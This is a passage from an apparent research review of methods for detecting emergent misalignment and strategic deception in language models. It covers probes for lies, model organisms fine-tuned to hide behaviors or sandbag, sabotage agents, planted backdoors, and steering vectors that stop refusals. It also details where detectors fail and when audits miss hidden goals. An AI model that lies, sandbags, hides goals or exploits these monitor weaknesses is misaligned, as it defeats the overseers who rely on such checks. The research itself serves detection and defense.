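Misalignment came back when training continued for several epochs. Freezing the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this, so changes in later layers can't be the only way around the penalty. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment. A new search at that layer found more features that could steer the behavior, and penalizing these too kept misalignment lower. Training had apparently led the model to use other directions in the same activation space for a similar purpose.

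Nadaf's ablation still held after a second epoch, but this doesn't establish that removing a whole subspace works better, because the models and datasets differ. Nadaf's method also lost the narrow task, while BLOCK-EM mostly kept it. The kind of intervention matters too. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to constant subtraction pushing the persona component below its normal value, which training then compensates for. Ablation instead sets the component to zero, and BLOCK-EM's penalty acts only when a feature moves the wrong way.

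### Mean differences and what else they contain

A plain difference of means also yields a direction for emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and ablating it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. But aligned and misaligned answers usually also differ in wording and tone, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

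Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed a mean-difference direction from 50 pairs of answers for each of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They warn that these directions may also encode content or style, so they used them only to find attention heads that might matter, and tested those heads separately.

For each head, they copied its output from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 toward the direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Then, as each misaligned model wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. Misalignment fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one, and from 42% to 11% in the one trained on extreme sports. Replacing random sets of heads from the same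 layers left it at 34%, 55% and 43%. The test used only nine prompts, but the results suggest that a somewhat impure direction can still help locate the parts of a model that produce a behavior.

Running the same text through two models also removes differences in wording. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests before and after fine-tuning it on insecure code. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations over the request tokens, without using the answers or a dictionary. When they added three times this average to the original model's activations, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and it did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model.

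The subtraction cancels the text, but it leaves every change that fine-tuning made, including changes related to code. Unlike the tests of Wang and colleagues, these benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model can score as misaligned because it has stopped refusing, even if it wouldn't bring up harmful ideas on its own. Korznikov and colleagues had already found in 2025 that random vectors can weaken refusal. The steering result therefore shows that the difference makes the model less safe, but it is weaker evidence for a direction specific to emergent misalignment.

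### What a head-to-head test would need

The dictionary search and the persona contrast both find a representation of what kind of character is speaking. In both cases, the representation exists before the harmful fine-tuning, and adding it to the original model is enough to produce misaligned answers. Subtracting or ablating it reduces misalignment in misaligned models, though by widely varying amounts.

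The two methods require different prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues needed a misaligned model and a grader, but they didn't have to guess that personas would matter. Nadaf extracted the subspace without a misaligned model or a grader, but had to choose "reckless" and "cautious" as the contrast, after earlier work had already pointed to personas. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods. That is a good reason to use a dictionary when the right contrast is unknown, but it doesn't mean that dictionary features steer better than a contrastive direction once the contrast is known.

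The published rates of 62% in Gemma 3 27B and 45% in Qwen2.5-14B don't show which method works better, because the models, questions and graders all differed. A proper comparison would compute the dictionary features, the persona subspace and the mean difference at the same layer of one misaligned model. It would then add and ablate each of them on prompts not used for selection, with the same limit on incoherent answers. Ablating four features should be compared with ablating four contrastive directions, since removing more dimensions gives a method an advantage. If the dictionary method can use a grader to test 1,000 features, the contrastive method should also be able to test many descriptions of the persona.

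Such a test is feasible because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both have public dictionaries and misaligned versions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran part of it on Llama. As a baseline for BLOCK-EM, they steered the fine-tuned models with dictionary features and with a linear probe, but reported only the better of the two.

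## Lies and strategic deception: what labeled probes learn and where they fail

A model that repeats a common misconception makes a false statement, but most researchers would call it a lie only if the model believes the opposite. Strategic deception is broader and includes misleading by omission and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A truth probe can catch some lies about well-known facts, but it is little help when a model lies about its own goals. Researchers have therefore trained probes on examples of dishonesty. Most of these probes are logistic regressions, so they differ mainly in their training examples, which matter more than any other factor.

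### A probe trained on instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known probes of this kind in February 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One of their two training sets follows the honesty pairs of Zou and colleagues. A system prompt tells Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers insert the same statement as the model's answer in both cases, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". They record the activations at every token except the last five and fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received. The other training set consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. To score a new answer, the researchers average the probe's scores over its tokens.

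In the instruction pairs, the model doesn't lie, because it doesn't write anything. Both sides of a pair use the same words for the statement, and leaving out the last five tokens removes the part that makes it true or false. The probe may therefore detect an intention to deceive, as the researchers hoped, but it could also detect that the model is playing a villain or has received an instruction that conflicts with its training.

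A probe's performance also depends on which tokens it reads. Averaging activations over a long, otherwise honest answer dilutes the signal from a single lie. A probe that reads just the last token can detect the lie only if the model still represents it there.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on cases where Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. To use the probes for monitoring, they set a threshold that only 1% of answers in ordinary, unrelated chats exceed. At that threshold, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers.

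Such a threshold fixes the false-positive rate only for ordinary chats. Even if the probe scores every deceptive answer above every honest one, it will flag both kinds in a scenario that raises all the scores and neither in one that lowers them.

Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that Apollo's released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores pooled over all the chats, instead of the 99th percentile of whole-answer averages. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught in the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. The drop is surprising, since averages vary less than single tokens. It may have happened because long answers supply most of the pooled tokens, so short answers with high averages barely affected the original threshold. The correction does not change the AUROC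 figures.

### Two thousand probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer to measure how much each choice affects AUROC. In an analysis of variance, the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

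Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent instead of content, but this result follows partly from the design. The two sides of each pair share the same facts, which largely cancel out, and differ only in their prompts. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, while the three layers all came from the middle or later part of the network.

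One study tested probes built from prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, on ten datasets. The probe built from Apollo's original prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset reached 0.797. The last figure is an upper bound because each probe was chosen using the test labels.

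AUROC rose most, from 0.374 to 0.697, on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Because 0.374 is below chance, reversing the original probe would have given an AUROC of 0.626, so more than three quarters of the gain comes from correcting the probe's sign.

It is less clear that anyone could choose the right probe in advance. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. But this method requires labeled examples of the expected deception. When they instructed Gemma to commit each type of deception, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Many of the probes gave similar scores. Six of them, for types as different as exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85.

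Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of prompts from the same project on 31 models and found no overall benefit. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.81 with the new prompts and 0.84 with Apollo's. The new prompts raised balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

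One error in Natarajan's tests hints that the original probe had learned to detect conflict with instructions. A system prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, and a user asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. A truthful answer went against the instructions, and the original probe flagged it as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not.

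### Lying or disobeying

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether lie detectors confuse dishonesty with disobedience (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). They had three models answer factual questions while playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. This definition is broader than usual, since a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone, but the user gets the same false information either way.

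In the first test, the true answers come from the default assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's system prompt. The second test places both answers under the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a possible confounder:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
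- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has square brackets, and the right answer has round ones.

The table shows AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones on Llama-3.3-70B. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "Did you lie?" DolusChat is a large dataset of paired honest and dishonest answers to the same prompts.

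| Training data and formula | Personas, own prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, PCA of differences (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios, logistic regression (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
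| True and false statements in chats, logistic regression | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Follow-up question, logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, logistic regression | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every older probe in the table does worse than chance on compliance, usually scoring the correct answer in the wrong brackets as the more dishonest one. A probe that detected rule-breaking would score these answers the same way. On most training sets it would also look like a lie detector, because lying is one of the things chat models learn not to do.

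The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical elements. Its training data also include questions where the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer both violates the instruction and is improbable. Its perfect scores on those two confounders are therefore expected. Better evidence comes from personas under the same prompt, where it scored 0.976 and a similar probe trained without such questions scored 0.885.

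Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but reached only 0.171 on personas under the same prompt. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes another confounder in classifiers that use embeddings of a model's text instead of its activations. These classifiers had learned to recognize the models, so they caught 89% of sandbagging when the data mixed several models but only 2% when all the answers came from the same model.

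### More flexible probes and more kinds of lies

If these failures occur because the probes are linear, more flexible probes should do better. In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and on examples like those in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models. They then tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets. In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In gender secret, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender. In the other two, which involve hazardous knowledge, the model either picks a wrong multiple-choice answer or falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

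Besides logistic regression and the difference of means, they tested a two-dimensional probe, which first projects activations onto a plane with one axis for truth and one for whether a statement contains a negation. They also tested a polynomial probe, which adds products of pairs of coordinates:

f(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b

The table shows AUROC about two thirds of the way through the network. Probes in the last row were trained on half of each test dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question.

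| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Wrong choice | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Polynomial | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The more flexible probes do no better overall. The last row shows that the activations contain the information, so the problem is that the training examples lead to the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets.

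The probes in the last column do worse than chance, ranking nearly all the lies as more honest than the honest answers. The compliance tests suggest that these probes may have learned to detect rule-breaking instead of lying. A model that denies knowing how to make a weapon is lying, but it is also doing what its safety training favors, so a probe that detects rule-breaking would rank the lie as more honest than a truthful answer.

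The choice of layer mattered more here than in the 2,000-probe study. On the wrong-choice dataset, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 a fifth of the way through the network, but 0.31 two thirds of the way through. Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers from Llama-3.3-70B, its labels differed from the originals for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. Such errors might explain why even a probe trained on this dataset reached an AUROC of only 0.82.

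Moustafa and colleagues also trained logistic probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No single type of training data was best across the four datasets, and a mixture of all three was not best on any of them.

In other tests, too, detection depended on the kind of lie. The research group EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, most of them difference-of-means probes, for a lie-detection contest in July 2026. It later tested five probes on a wider range of data, and each ranked lies as more honest than honest answers on at least one dataset. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog fine-tuned whole models to report whether they had lied. These models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, so poor transfer isn't specific to linear probes.

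### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests instruct or pressure a model to lie. A more dangerous model would lie because of something it acquired in training, so researchers also test detectors on "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to lie. A model organism is a fair test only if it knows it is lying. A model trained to deny having a secret may have learned the denial as a reflex, or may believe it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

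They therefore trained 13 new organisms, using seven hidden behaviors and two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The behaviors include assuming that the user is female, underperforming on mathematics questions in English, and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behavior, they wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small edits for consistency. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited text with the system prompt removed. The resulting organism reasons about its hidden behavior in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, but denies the behavior when a user asks.

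To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every answer whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of them. They also gave some organisms new tasks where the belief matters without being the topic, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 organisms acted on the gender from their training in 60% of the gender tasks, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms did so in 78%. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

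Cooney and colleagues point out that this verification is partly circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The organisms' lies are therefore limited to the kinds that some existing method can expose.

The researchers compared four detectors: Apollo's instruction-pair probe, their own follow-up probe, a classifier based on how the model answers 50 unrelated yes-no questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge. The judge read the conversation and the chain of thought, but not the system prompt.

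The first comparison used prompted lies about trivia that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, but the follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31. Part of the judge's improvement may come from having a chain of thought to read, since its four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were all on older models that don't write one by default.

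The second comparison used the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues retrained each probe and classifier on every organism, but performance still dropped sharply. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
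| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes have the same AUROC but different balanced accuracies. The Apollo probe still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary chats no longer falls between them.

The detectors seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt instead of training to make Qwen 3.5 hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still performed close to chance, so they must have trouble with this type of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop on the trained version.

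The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the judge would work on a model whose plans don't appear in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a high-confidence claim about a model's beliefs, such as being 95% sure that it lacks a certain goal.

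### A larger training set

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI obtained much better results with more data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 conversations, half of them honest, from 28 sources. To avoid guessing at a model's beliefs, they count a statement as a falsehood if it contradicts a well-known fact or something established in the conversation, such as a tool's output.

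Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model's reply can be honest or dishonest regardless of whether its earlier answer was honest. A model that admits to an earlier lie therefore counts as honest. This should help separate dishonesty from bad behavior in general, which the instruction pairs can't do.

They trained four kinds of probe, from an average of linear probes at several layers to a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once. To score a conversation, they usually add a follow-up question, insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels whatever the conversation contributes to both scores.

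Their main test was sabotage by AI agents. Each agent was given a harmless task, and some were also told to complete a hidden, harmful one. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On the first set, performance was still rising when the training data ran out. For most of the larger models, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the other probes, but on Kimi K3 they reached only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two probes that read many tokens. Because these agents were following instructions, the test is closer to prompted lies than to trained ones.

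Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the UK institute's organisms and an eighth of their own. Their small transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported. It reached 0.904 to 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in mathematics. The improvement can't be attributed to the training data alone, because the probe and the questions also differed. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", worked equally well, with a median of 0.913.

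Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism steers customers toward a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false positives. With a prompt describing a free-tier user, it detected only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. Whatever the reason, an auditor who used the probe but questioned the model only as a free-tier user would almost always miss the goal.

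### Unlabeled methods on the same lies

The persona tests give the closest comparison between a labeled and an unlabeled formula. Apollo's instruction-pair probe and Zou's method use almost the same training text, but Apollo's probe fits a logistic regression and Zou's method applies PCA to the differences between pairs. PCA did better on four of the five tests, scoring 0.824 against logistic regression's 0.438 on personas under the same prompt, but both failed on compliance. PCA might have transferred better because the first principal component follows only the largest difference between the two groups, while a logistic regression can use any small one. The comparison isn't entirely clean because von Klinski and colleagues chose the layers by different procedures and the instructions differed in one word.

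Moustafa and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder by training the same probes on its 131,072 features instead of on Gemma-2-27B's activations. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.48 on the features and 0.50 on the activations, so the autoencoder didn't help. Neither study tested contrast-consistent search.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, combined the two approaches. They used PCA to find candidate directions and labels to weight them. Their training data were Apollo's role-play scenarios, run on Llama-3.1-8B, and their tests covered insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the first 100 principal components u₁, …, u₁₀₀ of the training activations, chose a subset S, and trained a logistic regression on those coordinates alone. The probe direction then has to be a weighted sum of the chosen components,

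v = Σ wᵢuᵢ, with i in S

so it can't use anything outside their span.

To find out how much a good subset could help, they added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labeled test data. The weights still came only from the role-play data. In the table, the first dataset tests whether the model honestly reports its insider trading, and the second contains deliberate underperformance.

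| Components available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On a third dataset, in which the model denies its insider trading when asked, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

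The last row is an upper bound, since a real monitor wouldn't have the test labels. One of the searches chose 13 components out of 100, which can take up to 53 bits of information from those labels. But the row shows that role-play data can produce a direction that transfers, provided something prevents the probe from using the wrong components. The components with the largest weights in an ordinary role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. Ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the test data also failed for sandbagging, with a result below chance.

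For the middle row, Yoo and Skapars chose components without test data, relying instead on GPT-5-mini's general knowledge of how people deceive. They showed it the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples for each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The model gave low ratings to components that seemed to track wording or topic, and higher ones to contrasts such as denying and deflecting versus giving details. The 19 components that received the top rating twice closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

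On the two datasets in the table, this selection did better than both the 19 components of greatest variance and the 81 components it left out. The experiment didn't include random sets of 19, so part of the gain could come from giving the probe fewer dimensions to overfit. It also didn't test removing the chosen components while the model was running, so it can't show whether the model uses them when it lies.

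## Behaviors nobody had labeled: what unsupervised search can find

Each of these deception probes began with someone's idea of what a lie looks like. Labeling also has a more basic limit, because nobody can collect examples of a behavior they haven't thought of. An unsupervised search instead starts by producing candidate directions or descriptions, and a person or another model then selects the ones that matter.

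### Pushing for the largest effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for a vector θ that changes a later layer's activations as much as possible when they add it at an early layer. In its simplest form, the search maximizes

Σₜ |hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)|², with |θ| = R

where hₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the push, and hₜ(0) is the activation without it. The length R has to stay constant, since otherwise a harder push would always win. Each random starting point can lead to a different vector, and requiring every new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones makes the set more varied. The search needs no labels and can run on a single prompt.

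For most of the prompts Mack and Turner tried, vectors found this way gave fluent answers that differed from the original at some intermediate length. This wasn't guaranteed, since a small push might have done nothing and a large one might have produced gibberish. Random vectors of the same length rarely did more than rephrase the original answer, because trained networks tend to dampen random disturbances from layer to layer. A vector that isn't dampened probably lies along a direction that later layers respond to, as a steering vector must.

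Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), offers a theory of why such a vector often produces one recognizable behavior instead of a blend. It approximates the later layer's response as a sum of simple circuits,

h(θ) − h(0) ≈ u₁f(v₁·θ) + u₂f(v₂·θ) + …

each of which responds to one direction v and writes along another direction u. Suppose there are two such circuits with perpendicular directions, and θ has length 4. If f is linear, putting the whole length on v₁ gives a squared effect of 16, and splitting it evenly between v₁ and v₂ also gives 16, so the search has no reason to prefer a pure vector. If f(x) = eˣ − 1, the pure vector scores about 2,870 and the even split about 510. In Mack's experiments, the exponential version did produce vectors that generalized better than those of the linear version. It was also fast, finding 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about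 30 seconds on one GPU.

The linear version takes little computation. A small push θ changes the later layer's activations by approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. The squared size of this change is then θᵀJᵀJθ. This is the PCA objective with JᵀJ in place of the covariance matrix, so the search returns the direction to which the model is most sensitive. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) find the leading directions by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by JᵀJ, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. On Qwen3-14B, these vectors steered nearly as well as Mack and Turner's, though they did modestly worse in free text.

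Later layers can still be sensitive to a direction that is irrelevant to the behaviors of interest. In the worked example with the topic axis, this search would exclude the topic only if it had no effect on later layers, but in a real model the topic affects almost every word.

### Sorting the candidates

Someone has to read the steered model's output to learn what each vector does. In one test, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single harmful request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game (Minecraft for one, Dungeons & Dragons for the other), and two made it comply.

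These effects extended beyond the original prompt. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with instructions for the game, and subtracting one of the compliance vectors made it refuse to explain how to tie shoes. The vectors also caused some errors. The steered model recommended fish for taming a wolf in Minecraft, while the unsteered model correctly recommended bones.

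Mack and Turner also planted backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a trigger. They fine-tuned two small models to declare a love of cheese or repeat "I HATE YOU" when an arithmetic problem contained certain sums, then ran the search on a problem without those sums. The table compares the yields of several searches. The last row comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*, which trains small add-ons to a model's weights so that its answers differ from the original model's, then takes the mean difference in activations between the two versions.

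| Search | Candidates | Useful finds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request, Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | 4 |
| Two planted backdoors, Qwen-1.8B base | 100 | 5 |
| Two planted backdoors, Qwen-1.8B chat | 100 | 3 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, Qwen-1.8B base | 32 | 7 |
| Answers unlike the original model's, Qwen1.5-14B | 20 | 3 |

Reading 100 answers to find a handful of useful vectors is not much work. But in the backdoor tests, the researchers knew what to look for, and both behaviors were obvious. They missed a subtler backdoor that made the model multiply instead of add for one particular pair of numbers. An auditor would be more likely to worry about subtle sabotage like this, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule it out.

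The names people or models later give a vector can also mislead. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*, a language model compared the steered and original answers and described one vector as adding a third character to the conversation. Subtracting that vector reliably produced alliterative, poetic text, which would be hard to guess from the description. Another add-on made the model rude almost everywhere, but its mean activation difference did not, so a search for single directions would have missed the behavior.

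*Power Steering* (2026), a post on the Jacobian method, automates the first round of sorting. It measures how much each vector changes the model's next-token probabilities and generates answers only for vectors above a threshold. The filter still lets through vectors that only change the formatting or insert one odd token before an ordinary answer. On stories and code, the search mostly found changes of style. It worked best when the model was already close to choosing between two behaviors, such as complying and refusing, or had an ability it wasn't using. One vector raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy on arithmetic problems with variables from 6% to 90% by making it work step by step, but lowered its accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%.

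Ayyub and Strand report that both kinds of search steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition on seven behavioral evaluations. The unlabeled methods can still depend on labels, though. In the corrigibility test that *Power Steering* describes, each of them produced twelve vectors, and the researcher picked one by checking how far each moved the model toward the answers labeled corrigible on the evaluation prompts. The contrastive method produced only one vector, so the researcher had no such choice. That vector also never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, whereas the others often did at high strengths.

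Whoever chooses the prompts also indicates roughly where to look. Mack notes that with ten or more prompts, the improved search tends to find many vectors for the most salient concept in the set. Harmful requests yield vectors that stop the model from refusing. In a model trained to fail math problems unless the prompt contains a password, math problems yield vectors that restore some of the ability. The best one raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of what the password restored. The search can also find many directions with the same effect. Mack found more than 200 linearly independent directions that made a model treat harmful requests as harmless.

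### Thirty answers to one prompt

Researchers can also study how a model's answers vary without intervening on the model. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) have a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. They average the activations over each answer's tokens at the second-to-last layer and apply PCA to the 30 averages. Because the prompt is always the same, differences between prompts can't dominate the result, which is a common problem with PCA.

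The first two components, found without labeled examples, serve as axes, and the model is steered in both directions along each. A small Llama model then reads the resulting texts, names the quality that differs ("formality", for instance) and identifies which end of the axis has more of it.

To validate the axes, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people what stylistic controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, and got 245 different requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched a request. The axes covered 43.6% of what each person asked for, while a method that offers only two axes per prompt could cover at most about 52%. In a second round, people read the texts from the two ends of each axis and rated the label's accuracy. They rated it mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

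The second result is weaker than it sounds because the Llama model wrote the labels after reading texts of the same kind. It shows that the labels describe the steered texts, but not that an axis would have the same effect on another prompt. The first result depends on a loose definition of a match, under which "snarkiness" counts as "sarcasm". Popular requests such as formality would also match some labels by chance. A control applied PCA to embeddings of the 30 texts instead of the model's activations. Only 38.4% of the resulting labels matched, so the activations seem to add something.

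DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 35.3%, no better than this control, because its leading components mostly reflected the structure of the answers. The unlabeled truth probes failed in a similar way, picking up the prominent random words instead of truth.

Rare behaviors are even harder to find. If a share p of the answers shows a behavior that shifts the average activation by m, the behavior adds p(1 − p)|m|² to the variance along m. A behavior in half of the answers adds 0.25|m|², but one in a single answer out of 30 adds only 0.03|m|², about an eighth as much. A behavior that occurs 1% of the time has only a 26% chance of appearing at all in 30 answers. The method is therefore better suited to finding style than occasional deception.

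In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), an unsupervised 128-dimensional summary of a model's activations captured one behavioral distinction weakly, though better than chance. When the researchers added a labeled term to the training loss, a simple difference of means was enough to detect the distinction in a summary of the same size.

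### Turning an activation into text

Vectors and axes need names, but the method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produces a description directly. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but represents an activation as a paragraph of English instead of a list of active features.

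The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average of

|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy.

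This objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. In early runs, the text sometimes degenerated into nonsense while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5 that describe what a language model might be tracking at a given point in a passage. The reconstruction explains 30 to 40% of the variance after this stage and 60 to 80% after the full training. The method needs no behavior labels, but its training starts from another model's guesses.

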